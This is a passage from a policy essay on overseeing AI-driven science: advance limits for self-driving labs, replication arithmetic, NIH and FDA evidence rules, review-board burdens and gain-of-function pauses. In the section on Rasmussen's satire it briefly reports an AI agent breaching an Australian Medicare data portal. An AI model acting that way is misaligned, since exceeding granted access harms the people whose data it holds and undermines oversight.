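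This caution fits current practice elsewhere. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cites a study of AI agents in everyday use in which most ran only a handful of steps before a person intervened. A campaign with thousands of unsupervised choices would go well beyond that.

### A chemical screen

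Suppose a university's self-driving laboratory is looking for a cheaper way to make a known dye. A chemist and a safety officer approve 12 solvents, eight catalysts and 10 additives. Each reaction uses one of each, in a 2-millilitre vial, at normal pressure and between 20°C and 80°C. They cap the campaign at 2,000 reactions, $30,000 and three weeks.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The software chooses any approved recipe and temperature | Free choice |
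| It repeats a promising reaction, or abandons a catalyst after poor results | Free choice |
| It requests a thirteenth solvent | Pause until the chemist and safety officer have assessed it |
| A vial warms 5 degrees more than the simulation predicted | Pause and check the prediction |
| Three control reactions fail in a row | Pause and check the stocks and instruments |
| A vial passes 90°C despite cooling | End the campaign |
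| The ventilation fails or a gas alarm sounds | End the campaign |
| Someone changes a limit outside the approval procedure | End the campaign |
| The campaign reaches its goal, or runs out of reactions, money or time | End the campaign normally |

After a pause, a named person can restart the campaign by recording a reason. After a safety failure or an improper change to the limits, the laboratory needs a new approval. The team also has to define what "stop" means for the equipment. If the robots freeze, a hot vial may lose stirring and cooling, so a safe stop might mean continuing to cool everything while starting nothing new.

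If one reaction in 20 triggers a pause, the chemist will face 100 decisions in three weeks and may begin to approve them by reflex. The team should then revise the limits openly, or conclude that it doesn't understand the reaction well enough for limits to be approved in advance.

### When the limits are not enough

Steps that are safe individually can be dangerous together. The 30 approved substances form 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three. A chemist could check the pairs in a couple of days, but checking every group of three would take weeks. Leftovers from every reaction may also go into the same waste container, which can mix substances that no recipe combines.

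*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the same difficulty in software agents, where the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. *Safe-SDL* lists hazards from combining individually safe operations as an unsolved problem for networks of laboratories. This is a serious objection to simple lists of permitted materials, but a reviewer who approved each reaction separately would also miss the hazard in the waste container. The remedy is to set limits on totals and sequences that account for what each container already holds and how much risk accumulates over many runs.

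Limits can also be wrong. *Safe-SDL* reports that incidents in self-driving laboratories have included overheated reactions, robot collisions and misidentified materials, typically caused by gaps in the limits, missing sensors or weak checks on AI-written procedures. In another case, a synthesis produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The standard measurement could not distinguish the two, so the system continued and eventually made a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but a limit on temperature or spending would not have caught the error.

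This makes advance approval better suited to improving a known process than to exploring a new one. Chemists can predict the heat from a familiar reaction fairly well. For an unfamiliar one, they may have to assume the worst and set limits so tight that the system has little left to explore. *Safe-SDL* suggests research into limits that widen as the system learns, but that could give the AI system influence over its own restrictions. A safer method is to run a small campaign and have people study the results before they approve a larger one. This requires a few extra approvals rather than thousands.

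People may also approve the limits as carelessly as they approve single requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that few people pay attention to, or understand, the permission screens that appear when they install software. The Toronto agent drafts its own limits for the researcher to approve, which saves time but could lead to the same carelessness. For hazardous work, someone other than the researcher should do the hazard analysis before seeing the agent's draft.

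Finally, a campaign can be safe to run and still have an unacceptable purpose. A robotic laboratory might stay within every temperature and volume limit while developing something that nobody should make. *Safe-SDL* leaves research intent and ethics to the scientists and principal investigators, and the Toronto system lets the researcher who wants the result approve the campaign. Neither provides the outside judgement that ethics boards, biosafety committees and the federal gain-of-function panel are meant to supply.

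Those bodies could use advance limits themselves. A biosafety committee, for example, could approve a campaign's purpose and materials and list the results that would end the campaign. The purpose may shift as the AI system follows its findings, particularly if it can propose its own hypotheses. The approval should therefore name the question under study, and the campaign should return to the committee if that question changes, even if every proposed experiment is still within the limits.

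## The case for requiring independent replication before results are used

AI-driven experiments can stay within every limit their reviewers set and still produce a false result. When the work involves salts, sugars or computer code, a laboratory mistake usually does little harm until a hospital or manufacturer acts on the result. People who put replication first would therefore let most AI-driven experiments begin without special permission, but require a separate team to confirm an important finding before anyone uses it.

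### How often a positive result is true

Suppose an AI system screens 1,000 compounds, of which 100 work. The test detects 80 percent of the compounds that work (its power), so it finds 80 of them. Its false-positive rate is 5 percent, so 45 of the 900 compounds that don't work also pass. Of the 125 positive results, 80 are true, or 64 percent.

The general formula uses the "prior", which is the chance that a candidate works before anyone tests it (here 10 percent):

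chance that a positive finding is true = (power × prior) ÷ [power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior)]

A separate team then repeats the test on all 125 compounds. About 64 of the 80 that work pass again, along with only about two of the 45 that don't. A compound that has passed both tests has about a 97 percent chance of working.

A failed replication is harder to interpret. About 59 compounds fail the second test, but 16 of them work, so a rule that discards every finding after one failure would lose a fifth of the true findings.

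These results depend heavily on the prior, which nobody knows exactly.

| Share of candidates that really work | Chance a finding is true after one positive test | After one successful replication |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |

AI could move a laboratory in either direction on this table. It raises the prior if it chooses candidates well, but lowers it if it makes testing so cheap that people try thousands of long shots. Findings from those long shots would need a second replication to reach the same confidence.

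The formula also assumes that the team reports its tests honestly and settles the analysis before seeing the data. If a team measures thousands of recipes and reports the best, as the GPT-5 project did, that recipe's result is probably partly due to chance. The team replicating it should then expect a smaller effect and use enough copies to detect it.

The most important assumption is that the two tests do not share an error. Suppose nine of the 45 false positives came from a contaminated ingredient, and the second team uses the same bottle. All nine pass again, and the chance that a twice-confirmed compound works falls from 97 percent to 86 percent. If half the false positives came from a shared fault, the chance falls to 73 percent, not much better than the 64 percent after a single test.

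### When a replication rule pays

Replication costs money and sometimes makes people abandon a true finding, so it isn't worthwhile for everything. Let q be the chance that the finding is true, B the benefit of acting on a true finding, and L the loss from acting on a false one. The average value of acting at once is:

q × B − (1 − q) × L

Under a replication rule, people act only if the second test succeeds. They gain B if the finding is true and the replication detects it. They lose L if the finding is false and the replication wrongly confirms it. The average value is then:

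q × power × B − (1 − q) × false-positive rate × L − cost of replication

The rule pays when the second amount is larger than the first, which simplifies to:

(1 − q) × (1 − false-positive rate) × L > q × (1 − power) × B + cost of replication

The left side is the expected loss that the replication prevents. The right side is the price of the replication plus the expected benefit people lose by abandoning true findings.

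For a finding with a 64 percent chance of being true, a benefit of $10 million and a replication cost of $50,000, requiring replication has an expected cost of $1.33 million. If acting on a false finding would lose $10 million, the requirement prevents an expected loss of $3.42 million and is well worth its cost. If the loss would be only $1 million, the requirement prevents an expected loss of $0.34 million, and people should act without waiting. The break-even loss is about $3.9 million.

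The $50,000 cost of replication hardly matters in this example, because abandoned true findings account for $1.28 million of the $1.33 million total. Paying more for a better replication is therefore often worthwhile. If the second team spent $200,000 and reached 95 percent power, the rule would be worthwhile for any loss above about $1.5 million.

The longer replication delays the use of a result, the larger the potential loss must be to justify it. Suppose the $10 million benefit would arrive evenly over five years, after which a better product would replace this one. Waiting six months would cost about another $0.5 million on average, so the original $50,000 replication would be worthwhile only if the potential loss exceeded about $5.4 million.

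At the other extreme, one replication may not be enough. With these numbers, a finding that has passed two tests still has a 3 percent chance of being false. If acting on a false finding could lose more than about $280 million, people should want more evidence before they act.

Replication may be dangerous. A second team that grows a pathogen to confirm a result exposes a second group of staff and neighbours to it, and this expected harm should be weighed in deciding whether to require replication. For hazardous biology, replication cannot replace approval before the original experiment, and it may need its own approval.

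A positive answer from the formula also doesn't show that replication should be compulsory. The case for a rule is strongest where the people a false result would harm can't test it, and where the person deciding to use it wouldn't bear the loss. A patient, for example, can't run a trial of a new drug before taking it. Laboratories that buy the protein-making mixture from the GPT-5 project have good reason to check it themselves, because they can try a small batch and will bear most of the loss if it works poorly.

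The same finding may need replication for one use and not for another. A chemist might reasonably try an AI system's new catalyst immediately to make a dye, but a drug manufacturer should wait for confirmation that it leaves no toxic residue.

### What NIH pays for

NIH already funds some replications but does not generally require anyone to wait for them. Through its Replication to Enhance Research Impact Initiative, which began in 2024, scientists with active NIH grants can ask for an outside contractor to repeat their work. In November 2025, NIH's *Funded Research* listed five of these contract replications, including one concerning mice used to study Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer, and another concerning a way to screen for diabetic eye disease from routine laboratory results. NIH chose Emory University as a replication centre for the initiative.

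NIH limited replication funding to about $50,000 per study, according to Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* (2024), a critique from a group that wants to reform research funding. That would pay for some laboratory work but not a large clinical trial. The group's more serious complaint is that applicants volunteer their own studies. Scientists who do careless or fraudulent work are the least likely to apply, so the money goes to the studies that least need checking. NIH also said it would not publish the results without the original investigator's consent.

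Those terms may have helped attract volunteers to a new programme. They would not work for a rule about using results, because a hospital deciding whether to rely on a finding most needs to know about the failures.

A larger NIH proposal would move the choice of studies away from the original scientists. *R3PEATS*, revised in May 2026, would spend $161.7 million over five years, including $74.4 million on four replication centres. Outside scientists would suggest studies, and a committee of external experts would review the proposed replications. The centres would plan in the first year and begin experiments in the second. Before each experiment, they would define success and failure so nobody could change the standard after seeing the data.

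An earlier version of the plan, NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026), listed "Confirm high-profile results before translation to the clinic" as one intended use. Supporters of a replication rule want something close to this, but the plan would not stop a company from using a result while a centre was still testing it.

The centres could also check only a small share of research. If they spent their entire budget on replications costing $50,000 each, they could run about 1,500 in five years. NIH-funded scientists publish far more papers than that every year. NIH plans to choose projects for their feasibility and potential impact. It should also consider how doubtful each finding is, because repeating an important result that is almost certainly true prevents little loss.

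A funder can instead arrange the replication when it pays for the original work. NIH did this in 2025 with its Autism Data Science Initiative, which funded replications of its own findings. A grant abstract reposted by Grant Engine describes a proposed independent centre that would check whether the results hold in different populations and settings. This approach suits AI-driven campaigns because the money and the second team are ready when the first result arrives. However, the funder has to pay before knowing whether the results will be worth repeating, unless it makes the second payment conditional.

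In May 2026, NIH also announced prizes of up to $50,000 for scientists who had built replication into their work and up to $5,000 for ideas about what to replicate (NIH, 2026). One winning idea was to test whether AI systems that measure animal behaviour, now common in neuroscience, give consistent results in different laboratories. Another was to set up an independent team to test published disease-risk formulas on new populations. A hospital could ask such a team to test a formula that an AI system had found in another hospital's records before adopting it.

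Prizes may not be enough to make replication a career. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has also proposed an NIH-supported journal for replications and null results, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The journal would give scientists somewhere to publish the work, but universities would still have to value it in hiring and promotion.

### Why drug regulators asked for two trials

Medicine has the best-known replication requirement, which the United States relaxed in 2026. In the early 1960s, Congress told the FDA to require "adequate and well-controlled investigations" before approving a drug. For decades the agency took this to mean at least two trials, so the second could show the first was not a fluke, according to the news agency AP (2026).

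The company developing the drug normally pays for both trials, so the trials are not fully independent. However, they use different patients and often different hospitals, and the FDA can inspect the data from each.

In 1997, Congress allowed the FDA to approve drugs based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and such approvals gradually became ordinary. AP reports that about 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs approved over the past five years relied on a single study. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one.

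In February 2026, the FDA made one trial plus confirmatory evidence its default requirement for approval. Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026). Companies previously had to persuade the FDA that a second trial was unnecessary. The change reverses that burden, according to *One and Done*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

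Prasad and Makary accept the statistical case for two trials. If a company tests a substance that does nothing, the chance of a false positive is 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two. But they argue that companies now rarely know so little about the substances they test, because developers usually understand how a drug works and can measure its effects on the body before a large trial begins.

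This amounts to claiming that the prior in the formula is high. If a trial has a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent and 80 percent power, a positive result means a 97 percent chance that the drug works when the prior is 50 percent, but only a 78 percent chance when the prior is 10 percent.

Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial, the kind that decides approval, at $30 million to $150 million. Suppose a second trial costs $100 million and the drug would bring $1 billion in benefits if it works. By the same formula, if we are 97 percent confident that the drug works after the first trial, the second is worth running only if approving a useless drug would lose at least about $10 billion. At 78 percent confidence, that threshold falls to about $1.2 billion. A single trial is therefore a sensible default when earlier evidence for a drug is strong, but it is risky when the drug seemed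 unlikely to work beforehand.

The FDA accepts this distinction in its June draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The guidance warns that one trial at the usual statistical standard may not be enough when the prior is low, for example because scientists do not understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well. The agency may then expect a stricter standard. Prasad and Makary would also consider a second trial for a drug with a "nebulous" mechanism. A drug that an AI system had picked from patterns in patient records, with no known reason it should work, would be a good candidate for a second trial.

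Their other main argument is that a second trial cannot fix a bad design. If both trials compare the drug with an outdated treatment, both can give misleading results. This is true, but it is a better reason to make the second trial different than to omit it. The draft guidance explains that two different trials are less likely than two identical ones to share a bias or other hidden flaw.

A second trial also protects against accidents. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column from December 2026, uses a hypothetical 4 percent chance that a supply or procedural failure ruins a trial. With two trials, the chance of losing both is 0.16 percent if the failures are independent. If both trials receive the same faulty batch of the drug, much of that protection is lost.

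Replication would sometimes be wrong even if it were cheap. Once a well-run trial has shown that a drug greatly reduces deaths, a second trial would mean withholding it from another group of patients. The FDA accepts that this would generally raise serious ethical concerns.

The new default may not be permanent. Makary and Prasad have both left their posts, and the guidance still appeared to be a draft in early December, after its comment period closed on September 22. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre for about 20 years, told AP that the scientific argument was sound and that the change would mostly affect drugs for common diseases. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that other former officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

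The European Medicines Agency is more cautious. It has accepted applications based on one trial since 2001, but it wants the trial to be "exceptionally compelling" and the statistics much stronger than usual, according to Clinical Supply Leader. In September 2026, its leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default. A stricter statistical test costs less than a second trial if the effect is large, but it reduces only the risk of a lucky result, not the risk of a biased one.

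### Results a computer can check

Some AI-driven results need no second experiment. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

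A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system found the proof, or on how many attempts failed first. The false-positive rate in the formula is close to zero, so a proof that passes is almost certainly correct even if the prior was tiny.

Two small risks remain. The checking program could have a bug, which is a good reason to run a different checker. The theorem as written in Lean could also differ from the one mathematicians had in mind, so people have to read the statement carefully, though it is far shorter than the proof.

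Laboratory results have no equivalent of a proof checker or a program test. A computer could recheck the GPT-5 project's cost calculation, but it could not tell whether a bottle contained what its label said. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, compares several kinds of AI research and finds that proof checkers and program tests can support much stronger conclusions than most other methods. But they show only that a result meets the conditions someone wrote down, so a program that passes every test on simulated patients may still fail on real ones.

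Much computational research falls between proofs and laboratory work. If an AI system reports that a new method classifies medical images more accurately, another team can rerun the code in an afternoon and catch many mistakes. The rerun would not reveal that some of the test images were also in the training data, because it would use the same images. The team would need to test the method on new images to catch that error.

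A replication rule should therefore require a computer check wherever one would settle the question, and require new experiments only for claims about the physical world. This would remove almost all the cost and delay of replication for mathematics and some software, but little of it for self-driving laboratories.

### Who should repeat the work

The original team shouldn't choose who replicates its work, for the same reason that a company shouldn't choose which accounts its auditor sees. The funder, or the organisation that wants to use the result, could select and pay the second team and receive its report whether or not the replication succeeds.

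Every checker has some bias. A contractor may hope for more business from the people whose work it tests, and a rival laboratory may be pleased to find a mistake. Setting the criteria for success in advance, as NIH plans to do, limits the effect of both biases. It also helps if the people who measure the samples do not know which ones the first team thought were best.

The second team needs enough information to repeat the experiment properly. Otherwise, it might fail to reproduce the result only because it stirred the mixture at the wrong speed. In NIH's contract replications, applicants must give the contractor their methods, protocols and any unique materials, according to Good Science Project. However, sharing materials can pass on a fault. If the original laboratory has mislabelled its cells and sends a sample to the contractor, both teams will study the wrong cells, and their results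 may agree despite the error.

The second team should obtain its own materials where it can and test the identity of any it can't replace. NIH already asks grant applicants how they will authenticate key materials, for example by confirming the identity of a cell line.

The replication must also test the claim that people intend to rely on. Li uses the term "claim drift" for moving from a claim the evidence supports to a stronger one it does not. If another laboratory repeated GPT-5's recipe and got the same yield of the same fluorescent protein, that would confirm that the recipe works for that protein. A company that wanted to make a different protein would still have little evidence that the recipe would work, since the original team had mixed results with other proteins.

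### Does a second robot count?

Whether a robot's repeat of an experiment counts as independent depends on what the two runs have in common.

| Who or what repeats the experiment | Faults it could reveal | Faults it would probably repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The same robot, on another day | Random variation, a single spill | Bad ingredients, poor calibration, software errors |
| A second robot in the same laboratory, with the same software | A fault in the first robot | Bad ingredients, software errors |
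| A robot in another laboratory, with its own ingredients but the same software | Bad ingredients, local contamination | Errors in the instructions or the analysis |
| A separate team with its own ingredients, instructions and analysis | Most errors in carrying out or analysing the experiment | A misleading test that both teams use |
| A separate team using a different kind of test | A misleading test as well | Mistaken beliefs that both teams share |

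A second robot running the same software therefore checks the hardware and, if it has its own supplies, the ingredients. Fresh stock solutions might have exposed the problem behind the GPT-5 project's uneven early results. But a second robot given the file with GPT-5's unit error would have repeated the error and filled another plate with only glucose and ribose.

Errors of interpretation are harder to catch because a second result can seem to confirm the first. *Safe-SDL* describes a self-driving laboratory that mistook a by-product for its target compound because the two had the same mass. The laboratory could have repeated the synthesis 100 times with the same measurement and made the same mistake every time. Using an instrument that shows how the atoms are arranged would have been more useful than having another robot repeat the synthesis. The dispute over the A-Lab's materials was also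 largely about how to interpret the measurements.

Using a different AI model for the replication may help, but less than it seems to, because two models from different companies may have learned from many of the same papers and so misinterpret a signal in the same way. At least one person who didn't work on the original campaign should examine the raw measurements, or the second team should use an older analysis program whose errors are well understood.

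Too much independence can make a first check hard to interpret. If a separate team changes the ingredients, the instrument and the method all at once and gets a different answer, nobody will know which change mattered. The first check should therefore usually be a direct replication, NIH's term for a repeat with the same methods. If being wrong would have serious consequences, a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea by other methods, should follow. NIH's proposed centres would do both kinds.

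For the dye campaign in the previous section, the university could send the best recipe to another laboratory, which would buy its own chemicals and make the dye at least four times. The second laboratory could use the same model of robot, but it should write its own instructions for the robot from the published recipe, identify the product with a different kind of instrument, and calculate the yield without the software that chose the recipe.

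## The case against adding new approval and replication rules

Outside approval and compulsory replication both cause delays, and opponents of new rules count those delays as a harm. A patient who dies because a treatment arrived a year late has lost as much as one who dies in a careless experiment, but only the second death is likely to lead to an inquiry.

The case for outside approval rests on multiplying a small chance of disaster by the enormous harm it would do. The same arithmetic applies to delayed benefits. Tuberculosis killed 1.3 million people in one year, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), a research and advocacy organisation. If a project had one chance in 1,000 of leading to a treatment that cut those deaths by a tenth, delaying it for a year would lead to 130 more deaths on average. That probability is invented, and nobody could estimate the real one with much confidence,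 but the chance that an experiment starts an outbreak is also very uncertain.

When automation shortens an experiment, a fixed wait for approval takes up a larger share of the total time. At Indiana University, a new protocol typically took 57 days to get through the full biosafety committee. A three-week robotic campaign that waited that long would spend nearly three-quarters of its 78 days awaiting approval.

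### Less review, or none

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to abolish review. The legal scholar Carl Schneider comes close in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), which argues that the boards overseeing research on people do more harm than good. Other critics want lighter review, or review of fewer projects. The American Society for Microbiology objects to the July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research but supports "a robust oversight process" for work on pathogens (ASM 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, is one of the 2026 policy's harshest critics but was among the scientists who were largely optimistic about the 2024 rules (Zimmer and Mueller 2024).

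NIH partly agrees with them. One stated aim of its draft biosafety policy, according to NIH (2026), is "removing red tape for low-risk research".

The serious objection is to adding another approval step before anyone has shown that the existing ones fail. Brenna Doran, a consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asks "what specific gap" a new committee would fill. For research that could start a pandemic, a reasonable answer is that funding agencies were judging their own grants. It is much harder to name a gap for low-risk work such as GPT-5's protein project.

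Opponents also doubt that a rule written for a few dangerous projects will stay narrow. The 2012 federal policy covered 15 agents and toxins. Its 2026 replacement covers any biological agent, and CIDRAP notes that an interagency group will also explore controls on privately funded work. Officials had good reason to drop the list, which would miss a newly designed virus. Still, researchers have some reason to expect that a narrow rule they accept now will be expanded later.

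### What ethics boards cost

Most of the evidence on the burden of review concerns institutional review boards (IRBs), and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has collected much of it. The worst case it describes is a study of a rare disease that used only samples already stored in a biobank. The university made the investigators work through a staff "IRB writer", who took six months to produce a first draft. Contradictory requests for edits followed, and approval took two and a half years. The institute later described the protocol, without names, to an independent board, which thought the study would almost certainly be exempt and estimated a fee of $1,105 and a wait of about seven days.

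The institute found this case through interviews, which people with a grievance may be more willing to give. Some of the researchers it interviewed described quick, constructive boards. Complaints may also be under-reported, because most of the researchers would criticise their own board only anonymously, for fear of retaliation.

The institute also cites a review of 52 studies, which found that boards varied widely in speed and in their substantive judgements, even on identical protocols. Local habits and interpretations explained the differences, not the level of risk. The review appears to be George Silberman and Katherine Kahn's from 2011, in which case its evidence predates the 2018 changes to the federal rules.

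If approval depends on which university an investigator works for, the review is a poor measure of danger, even though two reasonable boards can disagree. Disagreement is a bigger problem when a study runs at several sites. If each of ten boards had a 90 percent chance of approving a plan unchanged, and they decided independently, the chance that all ten would do so is only 35 percent. A team testing one adaptive AI system in ten hospitals might have to run several versions of it, which would make the results harder to interpret.

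NIH has required its multi-site studies to use a single review board since 2018. INVESTED, a trial that compared two flu vaccines in heart patients, was an early test of this approach. Sites that handed over their review got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 under the older arrangement. They also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work, and some still carried out parts of the local review. One trial can't establish how much time the change would save elsewhere, but the result suggests that duplicate reviews caused some of the delay.

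### Letting researchers choose their board

The Institute for Progress does not want to loosen the federal rules on research with people. Its main proposals would change who applies them and who pays:

- Investigators with federal grants could choose any registered board that met criteria their university had set in advance.
- The university would have to accept that board's decision and could not carry out a second ethics review.
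- The cost of review would appear as a line in the grant budget instead of being hidden in overheads.
- HHS would keep a public register of boards, take anonymous complaints and make more spot checks.

A university could still refuse a study for practical reasons, such as a missing biosafety approval or a lack of staff. If it thought the outside board had approved an unethical study, it could complain to federal officials, and the study would pause while they considered the complaint.

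This could help with AI-driven research in particular. A small college may see one adaptive chatbot study a year and have nobody who understands it, while a specialised board could review hundreds. Independent boards already handle a good deal of difficult work, and their share of investigational drug research rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021.

The danger is that investigators will shop for the most lenient board. The institute replies that every board must follow the same federal rules, and that a failed audit could put an independent board out of business. The second argument depends on the audits happening, yet the same paper rejects closer federal supervision of university boards on the grounds that the government lacks the capacity for it. Officials could watch a few large independent boards more easily than thousands of local ones, but they would need to start before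 the boards begin competing.

The evidence on speed is also too weak to support the proposal. The institute compares the published times of one independent board with those of a single veterans' medical centre between 2009 and 2011, and relies on informal conversations to judge that the centre was typical.

### The projects paused since 2025

Biosecurity rules have stopped work outright. In June 2025, NIH announced that it would end or suspend projects that met the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research in President Trump's executive order (NIH, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that grantees had until the end of the month, less than two weeks, to say whether their work complied.

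By July 2025, Treatment Action Group had counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the more than 40 suspended awards. Science's July 2026 report, which Huxiu republished in Chinese, similarly counts 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group also cites a letter in which NIH's deputy director flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Science reports that NIH has since paused at least several more studies.

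Most of the tuberculosis projects looked for the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 under the order's clause on making an agent resistant to treatment. According to Treatment Action Group, the projects were studying resistance that already exists in nature, and some were meant to weaken the bacterium. Other paused projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

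Treatment Action Group campaigns for tuberculosis research, so it is not neutral about these projects. A drug-resistant strain could also endanger laboratory staff. But a 2025 letter led by ASM argued that the suspended research was already under heavy scrutiny, and the slow spread of tuberculosis makes a sudden pandemic unlikely.

The pause shows the harm of stopping work before anyone is ready to review it, which is different from the burden of review itself. Harvard Medical School still listed the flagged research as paused in late November 2026, about 16 months after the suspensions became public. For much of that time, it was unclear whether the policies that the 2024 rules were meant to replace still applied (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The government could have avoided much of this by letting existing projects continue under their current safeguards until the new panel was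 working, and immediately halting only those that could cause a disaster.

### Will the new policy deter lawful research?

Gronvall thinks the July 2026 policy is intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease, according to SEJ's extract from Science's report. In the longer Chinese translation, she adds that researchers cannot always predict an experiment's results, which is why they do it. An investigator who has to predict the result before applying for funding may decide to study something else.

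The penalties give universities even more reason to be cautious. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal life sciences funding. A five-year ban would cost it $1 billion, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of a ban amounts to an expected loss of $100,000. The university might reasonably discourage a small borderline project to avoid that risk, even if the project is lawful and the scientist is willing to defend it.

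HHS responds that the policy preserves the development of vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, and replaces weak oversight with "clear, enforceable safeguards". In the same announcement, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya says that most biomedical research brings enormous benefits and that the highest level of scrutiny is for work that could create extraordinary risks.

This addresses the fear that the policy bans vaccine research, but not the fear that people will avoid permitted research because they can't tell what the policy allows. The White House promised in 2025 that its order would "discourage subjective interpretation" of the rules (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). Experts then called the order vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The policy took more than a year to draft, and scientists, including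 some who favour strict controls, still made much the same complaint about it.

Gronvall's claim about intent is harder to support than her claim about effect, though nobody has yet measured the effect. Researchers could compare the number of applications for pathogen grants before and after July 2026, but the 2025 suspensions had probably already deterred some applicants. Detailed guidance with worked examples, including some of AI-driven campaigns, would reduce the deterrent effect, whatever its size.

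### Virologists and AI developers

The virologist Angela Rasmussen objects more to where the burden of review falls than to review itself. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells recent AI mishaps as though the companies were virology laboratories and their models were viruses. "Lab 1" lets a new virus escape into a competitor's laboratory, then another into Europe, and eventually infects "the government of Australia". (The last apparently refers to an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026.) After each leak, an imagined member of the public insists more strongly on outside oversight of the laboratories.

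Rasmussen writes that real virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. She finds it strange that people accuse her profession of being unable to regulate itself while AI companies largely regulate themselves.

The July policy gives her some support. When a federally funded team makes a biological agent that an AI model designed, the scientist in charge is responsible for it. The company that built the model has no duties under the policy unless it also takes federal life sciences money. The scientist may therefore have the most legal responsibility but the least understanding of the software. Nextgov notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without calling for a ban on using it in hazardous biology.

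Her comparison has limits, even allowing for satire. A company can shut down a misbehaving program and fix the software, though it can't always undo the damage, while an outbreak may be impossible to stop. The rules on virology could therefore be about right even if those on AI are too weak. Her account also fits publicly funded virology better than private work, because the July policy encourages but does not require private work to follow its procedures. If she is right about the imbalance, the natural remedy is more oversight of AI developers, since the imbalance gives little reason to relax the rules for dangerous viruses.

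### What compulsory replication would displace

Repeating old experiments uses money that could fund new ones. NIH's proposed replication programme would cost about $32 million a year. The Institute for Progress puts the average cost of a standard NIH research grant at $664,000 a year, so the same money could fund about 49 such grants.

A compulsory rule could cost much more, depending on how many findings it covers. A four-year grant at that average comes to about $2.7 million. Replicating its most important finding for $50,000 would use 2 percent of the grant. Replicating ten findings at the same cost would use 19 percent, and a self-driving laboratory can produce ten findings in a week.

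False findings also waste research money when other teams build on them. That is a good reason to replicate results that people are about to rely on, but it does not justify replicating everything an AI system reports, because people will abandon or ignore most of it.

### Why prevented harm is hard to measure

These figures measure only the burdens of review. The Institute for Progress concludes that IRBs impose burdens "without clear corresponding gains in participant protection", but it also says their effectiveness has not been measured, so the gains could be large.

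There is little direct evidence that institutional review boards (IRBs) have prevented harm. The best historical comparison is with the time before they were compulsory. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, US government researchers withheld effective treatment from men with syphilis. Congress passed the law that led to the modern boards in 1974. A competent board would have refused that study, so the requirement probably prevented some abuses. But medical training, the law and press scrutiny also changed, and nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the boards.

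Estimates of the harm from delay have a similar weakness. The institute cites a calculation that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths. Such a calculation multiplies the number of patients who missed the treatment by the share it would have saved. This method works only for treatments that proved effective, and ISIS-2 was an exceptional success. A fair estimate would average over all the trials that boards delayed, including those of useless or harmful drugs.

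Prevented accidents are even harder to count. If a committee refuses an experiment, nobody learns whether it would have gone wrong. More often, the committee asks for a change, or the scientist designs a safer experiment because a committee will read the plan, and that benefit never appears in the committee's files.

Serious accidents are also rare. Suppose one project in 10,000 causes a serious accident without review, and review halves the rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 470,000 projects with review and as many without. Even if so many existed, it would be wrong to leave dangerous projects unreviewed for the comparison.

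Low-risk work could provide more evidence about how well review works. A university could randomly assign routine protocols to either one reviewer or the full committee, then compare the mistakes each route caught and the near misses that followed. Committees could also record every change they required and ask outside experts to judge how much harm each change might have prevented, without telling them which committee had required it. Both methods could show which parts of routine review are worth keeping, though neither would measure the chance of a pandemic.

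### What one accident could do to the rules

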